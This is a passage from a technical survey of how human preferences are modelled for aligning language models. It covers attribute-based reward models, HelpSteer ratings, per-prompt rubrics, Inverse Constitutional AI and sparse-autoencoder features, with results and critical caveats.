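In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 features that they expected to matter. Eight are desirable qualities: helpfulness, specificity, factuality, relevance, readability, ease of understanding, enough detail, and a grasp of what the user wants. The other five are faults: bias, repetition, excessive length, ignoring the context, and ignoring the user's individual preferences. A language model rates each response on one feature at a time from 1 to 10, with 10 always being the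 best score. Response length is a fourteenth feature.

Go and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that all features have the same spread. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best fit the human choices under the Bradley–Terry model, with the weighted sum of the ratings as the score. The model uses one set of weights for everyone, so it fits only the shared direction.

For comparison, Go and colleagues trained a standard single-score reward model on the same data, starting from the small language model that had rated the features. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses to a prompt, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared that pick with a random one of the 16. On HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from Anthropic, the feature model's picks won 74.2 per cent of the time and the standard model's 58.8 per cent. On SHP, which comes from Reddit, they won 58.0 and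 56.4 per cent of the time, a difference well within the margin of error. These win rates are based on Claude 2's judgements and don't measure how accurately either reward model predicts held-out human choices.

Most of the gain on HH-RLHF seems to have come from asking a language model one broad question about helpfulness, and very little from having many features. The win rate was 70.7 per cent with helpfulness as the only feature, 75.4 per cent with six features and 74.2 per cent with all 14, with standard errors of three to four points.

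The advantage also seems to depend on having little data. A single-score model that other developers had trained on much larger collections reached 82.9 per cent in the same test. But the features help when comparisons are scarce. Go and colleagues fitted pairs of models to separate samples of the data. The two feature models in a pair gave consistent scores once each had more than about 500 comparisons, while standard models with that many comparisons still agreed poorly.

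The fitted weights are less trustworthy than the predictions. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, readability had a weight of +0.184 and helpfulness had the largest weight. With the smaller model as the rater, readability had a weight of −0.120 and helpfulness ranked ninth, even though the human choices were the same. Most of the features correlate positively with one another, which makes their weights as unstable as those on overlapping categories, so neither set is good evidence that people like or dislike readable answers.

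*Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports that 13 automatically discovered features perform about as well as these 13, and that larger automatic sets do better.

### Five attributes, or perhaps three

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, used human raters instead of a model. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, had about 200 people in the United States rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four other attributes:

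- correctness, which means including all the pertinent facts without errors;
- coherence, or consistency and clarity of expression;
- complexity, or how much expertise it would take to write the response;
- verbosity, or the amount of detail.

Rating responses individually scales better than comparing them in pairs. Four responses to a prompt need four sets of ratings but six comparisons, and the gap widens as responses are added. The attributes can also be used to control a model's output. NVIDIA's SteerLM method trains a language model to produce responses with requested attribute values, so a user who wants short answers could in principle set verbosity low without comparing any responses.

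Wang and colleagues found that the four attributes together explain 73.0 per cent of the variance in helpfulness, which they take as support for the set. Correctness alone explains 72.7 per cent, the square of its correlation with helpfulness (0.8525). Coherence, complexity and verbosity together add the other 0.3 of a percentage point.

The overlap is even greater in the second version of the dataset. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three raters score each of 21,362 responses generated by stronger models. The last column below gives the agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

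| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

A rough count of the effective dimensions is K² / Σr², where K is the number of attributes and the sum runs over the whole table of correlations, including each attribute with itself. The count is 25/5 = 5 for five unrelated attributes and 25/25 = 1 for five identical ones. For HelpSteer2, the four correlations above would give a count of 3.4 if every other pair of attributes were uncorrelated. The true count must be lower, because correctness and coherence both correlate with helpfulness so strongly that they must also correlate with each other.

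Some of this overlap reflects real links between the attributes, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful, but some may come from the raters. Psychologists use the term halo for an overall impression that affects ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this effect in essay marking, where human raters' marks for different traits had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. Those correlations don't prove a halo, since good writers tend to be good at several things at once. On an adjusted measure of the effect, the values for two human raters were 0.36 and 0.47 on one set of essays, while the median language model's was 0.19. Asking people to rate more attributes may therefore add less new information than the number of attributes suggests.

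The attributes that add information beyond helpfulness are also the ones raters agree on least. Verbosity's correlation of 0.06 is a pooled figure, so, like the word-count result, it does not show that individuals are indifferent to length.

### Do attributes predict better than one score?

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published ratings and comparisons of the same responses by the same people, which a fair test of the two approaches requires. They trained several reward models from one 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4, and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. A standard Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5, or 92.7 when the training gave more weight to strong preferences. Splitting quality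 into five attributes made it easier to see why a response scored well, but did not improve prediction over helpfulness alone.

Written reasons did not help either. The annotators had explained each choice, but a model trained to write such an explanation before choosing scored 88.1, while one trained in the same format to give only the choice scored 90.0.

Careful rating mattered far more than the choice of attributes. With the same base model and five attributes, training on HelpSteer's ratings gave a RewardBench score of 66.1, while training on HelpSteer2's gave 88.8 with little more than half as many responses. The responses in HelpSteer2 were also better and more varied, so careful rating doesn't account for the whole gain. It also took a lot of labour, as *HelpSteer2* employed about 1,000 annotators and discarded roughly half of all the annotations.

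Much of what these projects discarded was disagreement between annotators. The comparison data include only the three most similar judgements of each pair, and exclude the 10 per cent of pairs where even those were far apart and a further 22 per cent where the average was about zero. This filtering is sensible if the aim is to find a clean shared direction, but it removes the differences between people that a preference basis is supposed to describe, so the remaining data cannot be used to measure the gain from personalisation.

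### Nineteen objectives, weighted by the prompt

The models described so far use the same weights for every prompt. ArmoRM, the reward model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), varies them by prompt. It predicts 19 ratings, called objectives, for each response. Five are the HelpSteer attributes. Five come from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 rated for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and overall quality. Five concern code (style, readability, complexity, explanation and fit to the instructions), one is safety, and three are overall scores from other datasets.

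A small second network, the gating network, reads only the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. It should put most of the weight on safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and almost none when the prompt is a mathematics problem. The score is the weighted sum of the 19 ratings.

Most of the objectives correlate strongly with verbosity, so any positive weighting would reward long answers. The researchers therefore first subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each objective, just large enough to bring that objective's correlation with verbosity to zero.

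ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. It gained most on reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3) and on difficult chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8), and scored slightly lower on easy ones. ArmoRM had also been trained on the rated responses and on ten collections of comparisons, so the gain may owe as much to this extra data as to the 19 objectives. The matched test on HelpSteer2 showed no such gain.

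The rank is certainly lower than nineteen, because the list includes several versions of overall quality and two of helpfulness, which Wang and colleagues kept separate because different judges had rated them under different rules. The changing weights also make the model harder to interpret. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, uses ArmoRM as a stress test and warns that no single direction represents it, because the effective direction changes with the prompt.

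Two people who ask the same question, however, get the same 19 weights. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted separate weights for each judge, but its judges were language models. Weights on a common set of attribute scores predicted each model's verdicts with 82 per cent accuracy, and the weights of different models had an average correlation of only 0.58. So a shared list of attributes with individual weights can describe judges that differ, at least when the judges are language models.

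### Categories from economics and psychology

While the attributes and criteria so far describe responses, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) categorises people's everyday preferences. It tests whether assistants notice when users' preferences change. To get data on real changes, the researchers assembled 52 preferences, four in each of 13 categories.

Six of the categories are concrete: food, activity, social settings, daily rhythms, media and environment. The other seven concern values: work style, achievement, planning, risk and novelty, communication, learning, and a category itself called "values". Each category draws on published research. The items on risk, planning and altruism follow an international survey of economic preferences, and those on social life and work follow personality psychology. Li and colleagues used both fields because earlier work found that economic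 and personality measures are only weakly related, and that each explains differences in people's lives that the other does not.

They then had 160 people rate all 52 items on a seven-point scale in seven surveys over 13 weeks. Unlike the Big Five, the 13 categories come from theory rather than from correlations between people's answers, so the number of independent dimensions could be well below 13. The sample is also narrow, since all but one of the participants were aged 18 to 39 and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training.

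It is unclear whether such a list would help a reward model. Someone's taste for spicy food or crowded places matters when they ask for a restaurant recommendation, but it is unlikely to determine which of two explanations of a tax rule they prefer.

The surveys also measure how long preferences last, which the response-based lists do not. Before each planned event in their lives, participants rated six preferences that it might affect, and they rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points. Some of that change is probably ordinary inconsistency in using a scale, but developers who estimate personal weights once may still need to update them.

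### A new list for every prompt

In 2025 and 2026 many researchers replaced a common list of criteria with criteria generated for each prompt, known as rubrics. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this as a general shift. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) explains that rubrics are useful mainly because they allow reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer.

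Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Its rubric has two "essential" criteria (using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq), three "important" ones, an "optional" one and a "pitfall" to avoid. A second model checks each criterion, and the reward is

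r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if not. The weights are 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, which add up to 5.3 here. A response that meets every criterion except the recommended dose gets 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. That is generous, since the instructions for writing rubrics treat a response that misses an essential criterion as invalid. In a second version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

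Gunjal and colleagues also tried judging every answer on the same four criteria: whether it was correct, complete, concise and practically useful. This worked less well than rubrics written for each question. They explain that general criteria miss what a particular question requires and the mistakes people commonly make on it. They don't give the size of this gap in the text, but they do measure how much the rubrics improved on a single overall rating. In that experiment, they trained a small model on 3,500 health conversations and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by physicians.

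| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall rating | 23.9% |
| One overall rating, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

On HealthBench, rubrics add 8.1 points when there is no reference answer and 4.2 points when there is one. This test favours rubrics somewhat, because it is also marked by rubric. On a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over a single rating was at most 7 per cent.

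The weights seem to matter little once the criteria are specific. In a related experiment, removing the labels, which ranged from "essential" to "pitfall", raised the score slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent.

None of these baselines is a reward model trained on human comparisons, and rubrics do less well against one. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports an average of 90.3 on three general benchmarks for Skywork, a single-score reward model. A judge with rubrics refined by training scored 87.2, a judge with no rubric 87.0, and one that wrote its own rubrics 78.5. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) likewise found that adding generated rubrics often lowers accuracy. Criteria help most when the prompt itself says what a good answer must contain. On prompts with precise instructions to follow, the judge with trained rubrics in *Support Vector Rubrics* scored 81.9, compared with 64.1 for Skywork.

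### What the criteria cost

A general list takes almost no work because its makers write it only once, but clinicians wrote 48,000 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, nearly ten for each. Models can write the criteria instead, and the table suggests that they do it as well as people if they have a good answer to work from. Without one, the score drops by about four points, so part of the experts' work has only shifted from writing criteria to writing answers.

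Several later projects also try to reduce that labour. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained a small model on 19,000 machine-made rubrics for creative and other open-ended writing. Responses revised with its criteria scored as well as those revised with human-curated criteria, or up to 0.026 higher, with scores around 0.85. *Rubricon* (2026) drafts a rubric with a single model call, which experts can then correct. It also examines whether the rubric can still grade stronger future models, since the experts' time is wasted if it can't. *CDRRM* (2026) derives criteria from pairs in which the human choice is known and keeps only those that lead a model to the same choice. This ties the criteria to real preferences but requires people to make the comparisons first.

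Rubrics written for each prompt do not reduce the annotation needed to estimate a new person's preferences. The weight a person gives to "recommends about 150 mEq" cannot be applied to the next question, whose criteria are all different. To carry a preference from one prompt to another, a developer would have to group the criteria under general headings, such as accuracy for the dose and thoroughness for the worked steps, and those headings would again be a fixed list of attributes.

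## Inverse Constitutional AI: comparisons rewritten as a short list of principles

Criteria written for one prompt do not carry over to the next, and attributes fixed in advance may leave out things people care about. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) tries to avoid both problems by having a language model read the comparisons and write a few general rules that explain them. The name refers to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model judges responses by them. ICAI reverses this, starting from the judgements and looking for the principles.

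Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this search as a compression problem. Given a set of comparisons and a language model M, they look for the constitution c that maximises

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n.

Here p_o is the set of original choices, p_M(c) is the set of choices M makes when it follows c, and |c| is the number of principles in c. Agreement is the share of comparisons on which the two sets of choices match. In most of the experiments, n is five. The definition only requires a constitution to reproduce people's choices, so a successful one need not contain their reasons.

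### From one comparison to a principle

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response gives three short instructions, starting with cold water. The other includes the same instructions in a page about the chemistry of tannins. The user prefers the short one. The algorithm processes this comparison in five steps.

In the *generate* step, the model receives both responses and the user's preference, and proposes rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. Here it might suggest "Select the response that is more concise" and "Select the response that mentions cold water". Findeis and colleagues found that one prompt rarely produces rules about both merits and faults, so they also use a second prompt that describes the choice as a search for bad responses.

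Many comparisons yield near-identical rules, so a program converts each rule into an embedding and clusters the rules whose embeddings are close together. For example, "is more concise" might be grouped with "avoids unnecessary words", a rule that came from a comparison about train tickets.

*Subsample.* The program picks one rule at random from each group. Let us say it picks "is more concise".

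The model then tests each remaining rule on every training comparison, this time without knowing which response won. For each comparison, it picks the response that the rule favours or marks the rule as not relevant. Suppose that, out of 65 comparisons, "is more concise" favours the preferred response in 30 and the rejected one in 18, and is not relevant to the other 17. The rule then applies to 74 per cent of the comparisons and is right in 30 of those 48, or 63 per cent. The rule about cold water applies only to the comparison it came from.

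*Filter.* The program drops rules that don't help to reproduce the choices and rules that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the comparisons, such as the cold-water rule. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones (30 − 18 = 12 for conciseness) and keeps the top n.

A model then receives the finished list with pairs of responses and chooses between them.

The testing step is the main advance over the 21-category pipeline, in which Vodrahalli and colleagues never checked whether a category could predict a vote. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a reason that the model finds after seeing the vote must also work on other comparisons. When Findeis and colleagues skipped testing and filtering on one artificial dataset, agreement fell from 86.7 to 51.7 per cent, which is about chance.

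Unlike a preference basis, a constitution has no weights. Each rule specifies a direction (shorter is better) but not how much it matters. To describe someone with different tastes, a developer has to write a new list, whereas with a basis they would only change the weights on a shared list.

### Why reversed labels make a better test

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. They used 65 comparisons to write a constitution and 65 others to test it, and repeated this six times with different random samples. They then did the same with every label reversed, so that the "preferred" response was the one most people had rejected. A larger run used 324 comparisons for writing and 324 for testing. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

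| Labels | Test comparisons | With a constitution | Without a constitution | Without a constitution, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 68.5% | 72.6% | 28.0% |
| Reversed | 65 | 66.4% | 26.9% | 72.3% |
| Reversed | 324 | 61.5% | 33.8% | about 66% |

On the original labels, GPT-4o scores 68.5 per cent with the constitution and slightly higher without one. Its training already leads it to choose roughly what people choose, so even a constitution of platitudes might score well here.

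With reversed labels, those habits lower GPT-4o's agreement. Without a constitution, it agrees with only 26.9 per cent of the reversed labels, so the rise to 66.4 per cent has to come from the constitution. This is good evidence that the algorithm extracted real information from 65 comparisons and that GPT-4o could use it. The larger run also supports this conclusion, though its gain was smaller.

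A list of five principles might succeed on reversed labels by conveying only that the labels are reversed. Somebody who knew this and nothing else could swap all of GPT-4o's usual answers and reach 72.3 per cent, which is higher than the constitution's score. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to the model's habits may bring out an "opposite persona", which picks the worse response even where no principle applies.

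Rules that have nothing to do with quality avoid both difficulties. The researchers built 30 comparisons from three such rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon to raspberry ice cream. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with 37.8 per cent of the choices on its own, 62.2 per cent with its answers reversed, and 86.7 per cent with a constitution, so neither its default preferences nor their reverse can explain the last result. Agreement was 75 per cent with three principles and 87 per cent with five, so the model needed more principles than there were rules. But the researchers tested the constitutions on the same 30 comparisons they used to write them, and most real preferences are harder to put into words than these rules.

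Irrelevant rules also serve as a control on real data. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) had a model judge 500 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, using a constitution of the cats-and-dogs kind. The model agreed with 56.6 per cent of the human choices. With a constitution that ICAI had extracted from 1,000 other comparisons in the same dataset, agreement was 60.65 per cent, only about four points higher.

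ICAI seems to make good use of small datasets, which matters for the cost of annotation. A small reward model trained on the same data reached only 50 per cent on the 324 reversed test comparisons.

### Constitutions for individuals and groups

Findeis and colleagues also wrote a personal constitution of three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users whose preferences differed. The first user had made 12 judgements and the second nine. GPT-4o agreed with 93.1 per cent of the first user's choices when given that user's constitution, compared with 83.3 per cent without one. For the second user, agreement was 94.4 per cent with the constitution and 88.9 per cent without.

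These gains amount to about one judgement out of 12 and half a judgement out of nine, averaged over six runs. There were too few judgements to hold any back for testing, so the algorithm had seen all of them when it wrote the principles. The experiment shows that a personal constitution is easy to produce, but it does not show whether personalisation helps on judgements the algorithm has not seen.

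The group constitutions use data from PRISM. Kirk and colleagues reported that participants born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high, while those born in another ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. To find out why, Findeis and colleagues took 30 comparisons in which people from the first region chose Mistral's response and 80 in which people from the second rejected Llama's. A constitution raised agreement from 58.3 to 77.2 per cent for the first group and from 57.1 to 61.5 per cent for the second, again without separate test data. Judging by the principles, the first group liked concise answers and the second often wanted more detail.

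That may be right, but the choice of comparisons makes it hard to tell. Mistral wrote the winning response in all 30 comparisons for the first group, so any principle that describes Mistral's style will score well, whatever people's reasons were. A simple check would be to extract a constitution from comparisons in which people from other regions chose Mistral. If conciseness came up again, it would probably reflect Mistral's style rather than the first group's regional preferences.

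The researchers also looked for biases by testing the same principles on several datasets, which is closer to what a preference basis requires. The principle "Select the response that emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched 58.0 per cent of the choices it applied to in PRISM, but only 40.8 per cent in Chatbot Arena. As a shared basis element, it has a positive weight for PRISM's population and a negative weight for Chatbot Arena's. The difference could come from the prompts as much as from the people, because PRISM's conversations are often about controversial subjects, where a neutral answer may be more welcome.

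### When two good principles conflict

Findeis and colleagues noticed that how well a constitution works depends on the model that applies it. Constitutions written by GPT-4o for reversed labels raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with those labels only from 35.9 to 39.5 per cent. In a separate test of one particularly good constitution, GPT-4o reached 70 per cent agreement and two Claude models reached 59 and 60 per cent.

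Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, centre their critique on this dependence. Their team includes Findeis and Robert Mullins, who worked on the original method. They divide the process into three jobs. A *discoverer* proposes the principles. An *annotator* applies each principle to each comparison and votes for response A, response B or "not applicable". An *executor* uses the constitution to make the final choice. In ICAI, the executor is a language model that reads the whole list and picks a response, so nobody can see how it weighs one principle against another.

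To see why this matters, suppose a user complains of a headache. Response A is "Take an aspirin" and response B is "See a doctor", a pair that *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses to illustrate conflicting principles. The constitution has three principles:

- Select the response that gives help the user can act on at once (right on 64 per cent of the training comparisons it applied to).
- Select the response that refers medical questions to an expert (right on 70 per cent).
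- Select the response that is better organised (right on 66 per cent).

The principle about immediate help favours the aspirin, and the one about experts favours the doctor. The principle about organisation doesn't apply to such short answers. Both applicable principles are sensible, and nothing in the list determines which should take priority.

A majority vote is tied at one each. The program that Clifford and colleagues use breaks ties in favour of response A, so it chooses the aspirin, but it would choose the doctor if the responses were swapped. A priority vote, which follows whichever applicable principle was most accurate in training, chooses the doctor. A language model might choose the aspirin for a mild headache and the doctor for a sudden, severe one. That is probably the best policy of the three, but it isn't in the constitution.

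Duplicate principles can also change the outcome. If the discoverer adds "Select the response that makes a specific recommendation", the response recommending aspirin may win the majority vote by two to one, although nobody's preferences have changed. Personal weights would resolve the conflict explicitly. Someone who weights immediate help at 0.9 and expert advice at 0.6 would get the aspirin recommendation, and someone with the opposite weights would be told to see a doctor.

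The original ICAI prompt has no rule for such conflicts. It tells the model to follow the principles if they apply and to choose at random if they don't. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) uses voting theory, treating each principle as a voter for whichever response follows it better. This at least makes the method of combining principles explicit.

### How often the executor changes the answer

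Clifford and colleagues measured how often the same principles lead to different choices when different executors apply them. They used AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six language models, and selected a constitution of 30 principles for each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model. With ICAI's principles, a language-model judge and a majority vote agreed on 73.4 per cent of the test comparisons and made opposite choices on the rest.

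The judge matched 64.5 per cent of the human choices, against 60.7 per cent for the majority vote. When the two disagree, exactly one of them must be right, so these figures imply that the judge was right in about 57 per cent of the disagreements. The judge evidently adds something useful that is not in the constitution, such as filling in missing criteria or ignoring silly ones. A developer who reads only the constitution will not see this contribution.

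The principles were often poor. In one combination (AlpacaEval with the model DeepSeek v3.1), the median principle applied to 0.4 per cent of the 520 training comparisons, or about two, and was right every time. At least half of the principles applied to none of the 128 test comparisons. One constitution included preferences for "more specific hashtags" and for no unnecessary spacing. Henneking and Beger had earlier encountered the same problem when ICAI produced a principle about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce.

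### Attempts to write better principles

Henneking and Beger first asked the model for more general principles and replaced the random pick from each cluster with the principle nearest its centre. In a second version, they also grouped comparisons by how the two responses differed in content, style or sentiment, and wrote principles from three similar comparisons at a time. On comparisons from UltraFeedback chosen because one response had a much higher rating, test accuracy rose from 71.2 to 73.8 per cent with the first version and to 76.2 per cent with the second. On the ordinary harmlessness data, where the differences are subtler, accuracy barely changed, from 60.65 to 60.75 per cent.

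ICAI+, the refined method from Clifford and colleagues, tests candidate principles on up to 100 training comparisons and drops the weak ones early. In most runs, it discards a principle that applies to fewer than 2 per cent of the comparisons or is right less than 55 per cent of the time. If a principle is right between 55 and 65 per cent of the time, the model rewrites it using examples where it succeeded and failed. The rewrite often adds an exception. For example, one finished principle favours specific details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

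The table shows averages over the 18 combinations, all on test data. "Boosted trees" are many small decision trees whose outputs are summed.

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with the judge, ICAI | Agreement with the judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
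| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The judge's one-point gain is well within the margin of error. More importantly, with better principles the majority vote becomes almost as accurate as the judge, and a developer can check a majority vote by hand. The exceptions written into the principles may help the majority vote by settling some conflicts in advance.

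A single decision tree can represent exceptions and priorities, but it performs worst with ICAI's principles and still trails the majority vote with ICAI+. Clifford and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A decision tree tests one principle at a time, and to reproduce a majority vote over d principles exactly (for odd d), it needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points, which is 2¹⁴ = 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority vote over the same principles needs only 2 × 29 + 1 = 59. Any tree small enough to read will therefore tend to follow a few principles in order of priority, even if adding up many weak signals would predict better.

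Some of ICAI+'s principles are very broad, such as the one that favours "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This is close to an instruction to pick the better answer, and it leaves most of the judgement to whichever model applies it. The published results also do not include a judge without a constitution, so they cannot show how much of the 65.5 per cent is due to the principles. On AlpacaEval's original labels, GPT-4o had done better without a constitution.

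Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, try to get richer reasons before writing the principles. They make simulated personas debate why one response won, then extract principles from the competing arguments. They report better predictions on average than earlier principle-based methods on two benchmarks of creative preferences. This may help when a choice involves several considerations, though the arguments still come from a model and not from the people who chose.

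*Beyond Preferences* (2026) extends ICAI by grounding its principles in human reasons and values. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to ICAI's when they saw each as a whole, but when they rated the principles one by one, there was no significant difference on six of the seven scales. People's views of a whole list evidently can't be inferred from their views of its items. Factuality, for example, mattered a good deal in their choice between whole constitutions but ranked only tenth of 20 when they rated principles individually.

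### Models disagree about what a principle means

An explicit voting rule makes the executor predictable, but the votes still depend on how the annotator understands each principle. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles and comparisons to all six models. When two models agreed that an ICAI principle applied, they agreed 72.2 per cent of the time on which response it favoured. With the refined principles from ICAI+, agreement rose only to 73.0 per cent.

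Some of this disagreement is noise. A single model gave the same vote only 80.5 per cent of the time when it repeated the task, even with its randomness setting at zero. Taken at face value, 28 per cent of votes differ between models and 20 per cent differ within one, so changing the model accounts for only about eight points. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average, and without it agreement between models on ICAI's principles would be about 75 per cent. Models reading the text differently is a real problem, but inconsistency within each model seems to be at least as large.

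Lists that people write have the same problem. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five open models whether responses in ordinary conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about showing a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent of them.

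Longer documents do not obviously help. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models OpenAI's detailed specification of how its models should behave and asked whether particular responses complied. Each pair of models agreed about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring values into conflict, so agreement on everyday requests may well be higher.

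He and colleagues borrow two remedies for ambiguous rules from law. One is to rewrite a rule until different readers interpret it in the same way. The other is to keep the text but specify how everyone must read it, for instance narrowly or broadly. On the five rules with the most disagreement, specifying a reading strategy generally made the models more consistent, although for some rules only a few of the strategies helped.

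A developer who wants to compare wordings needs a way to measure ambiguity. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026), raters decide whether a policy permits each of a set of cases. If x̄ is the share of raters who think the policy permits a case, the disagreement score for that case is 4x̄(1 − x̄). The score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.84 if seven out of ten think the policy permits the case, and 1 if they are evenly split. A policy's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases. The same calculation would work for a principle in a constitution, with comparisons as the cases.

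### Equally accurate lists with different contents

More than one clearly worded constitution may predict the same preferences well. Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on the same PRISM comparisons with two models. The resulting constitutions matched 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of the test choices when language models applied them, but they have little in common. The principles from DeepSeek v3.1 include understanding the user's concern, focusing on relationships and staying in character. Those from GPT-4o mini include inviting the user to elaborate, giving practical advice on cash flow and not mentioning previous recipe failures.

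The first list alone might lead a reader to conclude that the participants valued empathy, and the second that they wanted practical help. Both descriptions could be partly true, or most of the accuracy could come from the two judges' own standards for a good answer rather than from the lists. Predictive accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right. Movva and colleagues reduce the role of the judge by first computing numerical features from the responses and using language only to name those features.

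## What's In My Human Feedback: features that predict choices

Movva and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. For each pair of responses, they compute 32 numbers that describe how the two differ, without using data on which one people chose. A language model then names what each number measures, and a regression estimates which numbers predict people's choices.

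### From two responses to 32 numbers

The method begins by converting each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracting one from the other:

d = e(A) − e(B).

Whatever the responses have in common, such as their subject, largely cancels out. If both describe a weekend in Rome and only one uses bullet points, d should mostly reflect the bullet points. But that information is spread over many of the 1,536 numbers, and each of them also reflects other things.

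A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that rewrites such a list of numbers as a sum of a few ingredients from a fixed stock. The ingredients are called features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formulas. An encoder turns the input x into feature values h, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁),  x̂ = W₂h + b₂,

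where σ is a simple non-linear function that often sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

as small as possible. The first term is the error in the rebuilt input. The second is the total size of the feature values, so the network pays for every feature it uses, and λ sets the price. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used networks of this kind to compare large collections of text, and found, for example, that the model Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models.

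Movva and colleagues limited the number of nonzero values instead of penalizing them. Their network has 32 features, keeps only the largest values, an average of four per pair, and sets the rest to zero. They also allowed negative values. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, a negative value means that B has more, and zero means no difference. When they tried the standard design, which forbids negative values, the network learned many concepts twice, once for each response.

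The quota helps with the problem of remixed directions. Suppose half of all pairs differ only in brevity and the other half only in warmth. The features "brevity" and "warmth" describe each pair with one non-zero number. The features "brief and warm" and "brief but cold" reproduce the differences just as accurately but need two non-zero numbers for every pair, so the quota favours the first set. Eldagla and colleagues had no such rule for choosing among their equivalent sets of directions. The quota yields recognisable concepts only if pairs differ in a few recognisable ways at a time.

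Movva and colleagues chose to use 32 features, so we can't infer the rank of human preferences from that number. On Community Alignment, 32 features gave 24 distinct ones with usable names, and 128 gave 72. Using more features did not improve the prediction of people's choices, so they kept the smaller set, which also has fewer near-duplicates.

### Naming the features

To name a feature, the researchers picked five pairs on which its value was in the top 5 per cent and asked GPT-5 what distinguished the responses. The answer might be "uses emojis". They did this five times with different examples and kept the best name.

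Movva and colleagues tested each name by having a smaller model label 300 other pairs +1 if response A fitted the name better, −1 if response B did, and 0 if neither did. The name's *fidelity* is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. They dropped every feature whose correlation was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many features.

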